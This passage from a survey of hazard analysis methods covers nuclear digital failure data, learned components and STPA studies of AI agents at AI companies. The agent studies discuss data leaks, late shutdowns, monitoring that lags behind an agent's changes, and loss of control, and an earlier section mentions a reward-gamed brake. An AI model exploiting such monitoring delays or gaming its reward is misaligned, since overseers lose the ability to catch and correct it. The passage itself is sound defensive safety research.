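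The regulatory review has moved slowly. In 2021, the institute planned to ask for formal endorsement in early 2022. In 2022, NRC staff proposed allowing companies to use risk information when addressing common-cause failures in the most important digital systems, and the agency's commissioners expanded the policy. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2023) submitted its draft for review in July 2023. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2024), the two organizations discussed the staff's questions in April 2024, and the NRC scheduled another meeting for October on changes to the draft.

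The NRC had apparently not endorsed the guide by July 2025, and the guide's status in 2026 is unclear. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) still described a two-day meeting that month as "pre-submittal". The institute planned to demonstrate the method there with a practice exercise. The text was still changing, since the title of the NRC's *Summary of July 23 and 24, 2025, Public Meeting* (2025) refers to "Draft Revision E2". The underlying methods have changed too, and EPRI (2026) lists new editions of both HAZCADS and DRAM from November 2025.

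### What the failure records contain

The NRC (2026) planned a workshop for February 2026 on digital common-cause failures, including what data could help to define credible ones. Its June report shows how much data American nuclear plants now have. The researchers searched the event reports that plants must send to the NRC and a broader industry database:

| | Reports to the NRC, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
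|---|---|---|
| Digital events | 43 of 1,580 reports | 636 possible events |
| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |

(In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software.)

Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns from 2016 to 2023, so a risk model that ignored them would omit a real cause of shutdowns. Their share of all reports to the NRC rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight.

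To turn these counts into failure rates, analysts also need to know how many hours the equipment ran or how often it had to act, and the industry database does not record this for software. Analysts could use the figures for the pumps and valves involved in each failure, but this would leave out all the software that had never failed.

When analysts know the operating time, as in aviation, they can estimate an incident rate. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of service, or roughly one per five million hours. The true rate is probably higher, because reporting was voluntary. The estimate is also an average over many different computers, so it does not give the failure rate of any one program.

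In the industry database, the causes of 89% of the hardware events and 61% of the software events are also unknown. More than half of all events involved radiation monitors or plant process computers, which PRAs usually leave out, so the most common failures are not necessarily the most dangerous.

Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) conclude in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the records can help analysts decide which failures to consider, but cannot yet support routine estimates of digital reliability. They say analysts may be able to use something like a beta factor when redundant copies of a program fail together. When one digital failure affects several functions, as when the reactor's alarm and trip share a controller, they recommend that analysts normally show the connection explicitly in the risk model, which can be done from the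 design without waiting for better failure data.

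## Hazard analysis of AI systems, and with AI systems

Failure records are even less help when a component has learned its behaviour from data, because developers can change that behaviour without editing the program. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes one such component, an AI that forecasts how hydrogen will spread if it leaks while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act before the gas becomes dangerous. The AI learned from 22 releases in a test channel 5.8 metres long and ten simulations of such releases, because no open data exist for the ship compartment where it is meant to work.

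### What learning changes

A HAZOP needs a design intent, but developers can only partly specify the intent of a learned component. A team could write "forecast the hydrogen concentration to within one percentage point" and apply the guide words "late" or "less" to it. But nobody can list the right forecast for every possible leak, and if engineers could, they would not need the AI. Some developers express the intent as a reward, a score that the program learns to increase. If an automatic brake loses points for collisions but not for needless braking, a car that brakes constantly will score well because the requirement is flawed, as it was for the A320 at Warsaw.

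STPA analysts have an easier start, since a constraint such as "the car must not hit anything" does not depend on how the brake works. The fourth step is harder, because they must explain why a controller gives a dangerous command even though its feedback is correct. They can look for the faulty instruction in an ordinary program, but a learned model has no such instruction, and the cause may be a gap in the training data. The analysis should therefore also cover the people who collect and label the data or decide when to retrain the model.

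An AI system can also be a controller and a controlled process at the same time, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). For example, an AI agent that writes software controls a company's files, while the company's staff control the agent. Analysts need to examine both the agent's process model of the files and the staff's beliefs about the agent.

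Flehmig and colleagues limit the harm from a wrong forecast by keeping the AI out of the safety function. A conventional controller stops the fuelling when hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn, whatever the AI predicts. The design is sensible, but the AI and the controller use the same sensors, so a sensor that reads too low could mislead both. An operator might also wait to act because the forecast looks harmless, which would leave the emergency shutdown as the only protection.

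### Two early adaptations

In 2022 Qi and colleagues developed a version of HAZOP for systems with learned components, called HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock and then steers itself in. The team divides the system into three levels and carries out a HAZOP on each:

| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Data from the camera | No action | Vehicle follows an erratic path | Camera briefly sends nothing | Add a guidance system that uses sound |
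| Development of the model | Labelling of training images | Wrong label | Model recognises objects less accurately | Someone labels an image incorrectly | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Layers that pick out features | Wrong extraction | Model loses information from the picture | Unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the picture | Choose a different type of layer |

HILLS redefines "more", "less" and "part of" for data, and adds five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label some of the data). Problems at the two lower levels count as "latent hazards", because they cannot hurt anyone until they affect the vehicle. If the team has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels, it can leave the inside of the model out of the analysis.

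The method is weakest at linking problems across levels. Analysts look for the same guide word at two levels and ask whether one problem causes the other. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. The guide word "wrong" also gives analysts little help, because they must already know what the right label or setting would be. Qi and colleagues don't report testing any of the findings on the vehicle or changing the vehicle.

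*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers on STPA and learned components, with applications from driverless cars to a smart television. Only two of the papers modelled how developers built the system as well as how it operated. To fill this gap, Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the developers' work and the layers inside the model to the control structure.

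Researchers applied an STPA-based method to an automatic emergency brake that learns from rewards. The unsafe control actions (UCAs) they identified include a developer designing an incomplete reward and a developer choosing the wrong training settings. They also identified a problem inside the model, where a layer takes in too much of its input at once and passes on too little detail.

Qi and colleagues correctly write that the original STPA cannot identify the developers' mistakes unless analysts model the development process. But the original method already allows analysts to draw a developer as a controller, just as they draw managers and regulators. The entries for layers fit STPA less well. The size of a layer would make more sense as part of a loss scenario, because it is not a command that someone gives in a particular context. Some of the resulting requirements, such as varying the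 training data, are general good practice and hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test.

The DeepSTPA paper rates its own method as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and STPA as doing so "partially", though DeepSTPA takes more time. The comparison was uneven because the baseline was the STPA by Sun, Li and Zio of a basic brake with sensors, a controller and an actuator. DeepSTPA used a much larger diagram of a learning brake, which was bound to produce more entries. The paper does not report testing any of those entries on a brake.

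Later work stayed closer to ordinary STPA. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the controllers include data scientists who modify the language models that operate other software. The analysts check whether each modification could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. Analysing modifications seems more practical than analysing layers, because the people who approve modifications can act on the findings.

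### AI agents inside the companies that build them

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have published safety frameworks that mention expert workshops and internal discussions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found no systematic hazard identification method in these frameworks. It applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier paper, in which an agent runs research experiments for an AI company that does not fully trust it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed a coding agent at an imaginary company, reconstructed from public documents.

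| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Six, including loss of intellectual property, research productivity and reputation | Six, including loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure |
| Hazards | 18, such as "LLM agent transmits sensitive data to external entities" | Eight, such as safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities |
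| Controllers | People (such as the safeguards team and an auditor), the agent, monitoring models, and software that passes messages between them | Safety and security staff, software engineers, and the agent |
| Example of a UCA | The safeguards team shuts the agent down too late | Safety staff stop the agent too late |

The shutdown command in Mylius's analysis illustrates all four types of UCA. The team might fail to shut the agent down during a data leak, shut it down when there is no leak, shut it down too late, or keep it off for too long afterwards. The second and fourth threaten the company's research rather than its secrets, so a rule to shut down at the slightest doubt would hinder that research.

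Some of Mylius's other entries depart from the method. One is a reset command that has no effect, which analysts would normally leave for the fourth step. Another is wrong feedback from an auditor, which is a cause of a UCA and not a UCA itself. These mistakes do little harm if the analysts still follow up each entry, but they make it harder to see whether the analysts have checked every command properly.

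Carlucci and colleagues link their late stop command to the hazard that the safeguards do not match the model, which makes sense if speed counts as one of the model's capabilities. They offer two general explanations, both possible even when everyone follows the rules. Either the warning reaches the staff late, or the staff recognise the problem but the company's approval procedure takes too long.

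Reversing the hazard gives the first constraint, that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. The second constraint is that if the safeguards fall short, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle.

Neither constraint includes a time, which makes it hard to test for a late command. Suppose monitoring takes 30 minutes to produce a warning, the staff need 20 minutes to decide, and the agent can complete a harmful change in 15. Faster approval would not be enough, because the warning comes too late. But the company could hold each change until monitoring had finished, much as the designers of the small reactor keep the catalyst valve shut until water is flowing. To test this, engineers could delay the monitoring report and check that the change waits. Warnings can come too late in practice,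 since Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their agents after a session ends, when a reviewer may already have accepted the change.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intent. This is a good reason not to apply guide words to the inside of a frontier model, but a weaker reason not to apply them to the commands around it. A team that applied "late" to the stop command would find the same unsafe control action.

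They also used STECA, which looks for gaps in an early description of a system, and found that the public documents name someone who can expand an AI's deployment but nobody with matching power to reduce it. They accept that such a person may exist inside the companies. Using FRAM, they noticed that upgrading a model could immediately make safeguards calibrated for the old one out of date, which is a concrete way their example hazard could arise.

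Barrett and colleagues used the parts of a control loop to organise the ways people could lose control of AI, since STAMP already treats safety as a matter of control. Their analysis is general rather than based on one company, and the losses it considers include economic collapse and human extinction. They give analysts AI-related prompts for the controller's decision rules, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and actuators, and delays. As an example, they apply these prompts to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, and group the scenarios by controller, actuator, process and sensor.

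The framework covers a simple control loop in operation, but it does not fully cover groups of AI agents, systems without a single controller, or AI that modifies its own training. Many worries about losing control of AI involve these cases, so the framework is more useful to someone running an ordinary system that contains AI than to someone worried about superintelligence.

The studies also differ on how to classify "loss of control" in STPA. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a loss, which makes it unacceptable even if nothing else goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe a more common view, in which losing control puts the system in a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Analysts have to choose before they start, because the choice determines which hazards they look for.

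Nobody has shown that these findings made a company safer. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and they decline to rank them without operational data. Mylius worked from a published sketch of a system. Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss, but testing this would require a second team to analyse the same scenario without STPA. The three studies are also not independent. Fillingham worked on both later ones, and both teams thank Mylius for advice, so it is not very surprising that two of the three single out a late shutdown.

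### Patients, caseworkers and citizens

Stefanakos and colleagues got further with their robot for breast X-rays because they were designing it themselves. Their STPA covers both the radiographer's and the patient's actions. The patient can tell the robot to stop, but is also part of what the robot controls, since its arms hold the patient's body in position. Patients would encounter the robot only about once every three years, so the designers cannot expect them to learn from practice.

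In one unsafe control action (UCA), the radiographer triggers the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable. The corresponding requirement is that the X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed, and the radiographer has confirmed. Engineers can test this by leaving out one condition at a time.

Using SHARD and STPA, the team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. It has not yet verified the changes on the robot or found out how patients and radiographers respond to them. The lock itself could make a patient hold an uncomfortable position for longer if a sensor wrongly reports movement.

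de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought in people from outside the organisation that runs the system. They studied Avola, which helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who can receive welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so the study is evidence about analysing public algorithms and not about machine learning. The city describes its algorithms in a public register, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system people could reconstruct from it.

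The study had eight participants, who came from the city administration, the ombudsman's office (which handles complaints against the city) and civil society organisations. Six of them drew on maps of the system in three-hour workshops. No benefit applicants, caseworkers or developers of Avola took part.

The researchers then used the maps in an STPA. The losses were wrongful denial of benefits, deteriorating performance and the inability to contest a decision. The hazards included decision logic that people cannot understand and errors that nobody identifies. In one UCA, a caseworker approves a wrong recommendation. In the scenario behind it, the city's records are out of date, and the caseworker trusts Avola because it seems merely to apply the law. If the city then treats each complaint separately, it may never notice a pattern. The city's own assessment of Avola gave no error rate and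 described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

Reversing this UCA produces the constraint that the caseworker must not approve a wrong recommendation, which is little help to a caseworker who cannot tell that the recommendation is wrong. A better constraint would require Avola to show the age of each record and hold any refusal that depends on an old one. Other entries are harder to use. "Citizen unable to contest Avola", for example, describes an outcome but not who should have done what.

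The outsiders did add things the register left out, including other channels for complaints. The ombudsman's staff were less convinced by the exercise, and one called it "a completely different way of thinking" from their focus on the people affected. de Troya and colleagues do not report that anyone tested the scenarios or changed Avola because of them.

### Language models as analysts

An STPA or HAZOP is mostly text in a fixed format, so it is natural to ask a language model to write it. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose loss scenarios for each UCA and another sort them into groups. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

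The first trial of ChatGPT for STPA is now mainly of historical interest. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used it to analyse an emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might not be reliable enough without human intervention.

In a later trial, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (*Large language models powered system safety assessment*, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. They also found weaknesses in both models' work, although ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions better. Newer models may do considerably better.

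HAZOP worksheets written without human help did much worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The suggested safeguards were mostly procedures. For the small reactor, that would mean telling the operator to check the water valve instead of fitting a flow switch, which depends on the operator remembering to check.

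Checking every entry in a model's draft hazard analysis would not reveal omissions, because the model could list ten correct hazards and still miss the most important one. To count what a model misses, researchers need a reference list of hazards, and *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that the literature contained no structured set of STPA results to use for this. The method in that paper has a language model list every sensor, controller and actuator in a document, then combines them systematically with possible unsafe actions. This should reduce careless omissions, but it cannot help with anything the document leaves out.

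The software around the model can also create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. One unsafe control action is that the tool emails a report while its checks still show unresolved errors, and the corresponding constraint is to hold the report until someone has resolved them. Another is that the tool attributes two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model. Analysts have seldom included their own software in the control structure, which is a fairer account than the paper's claim that classical STPA never raises such hazards.

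People can also make mistakes when they review the drafts. In their study of coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. A safety engineer who starts from a finished hazard table could have the same problem, and it would be worst for omitted hazards, because the table has no entry to question.

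Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, explore a more limited role for language models, supporting the early stages of a HAZOP. They use a portable system for producing drinking water as their example, giving the model worked examples and dividing the task into steps. A team that wants such help could write its own list of hazards before looking at the model's, to avoid starting from the model's ideas. The overlap between the two lists would also give the team a rough minimum for the number of hazards missing from both.
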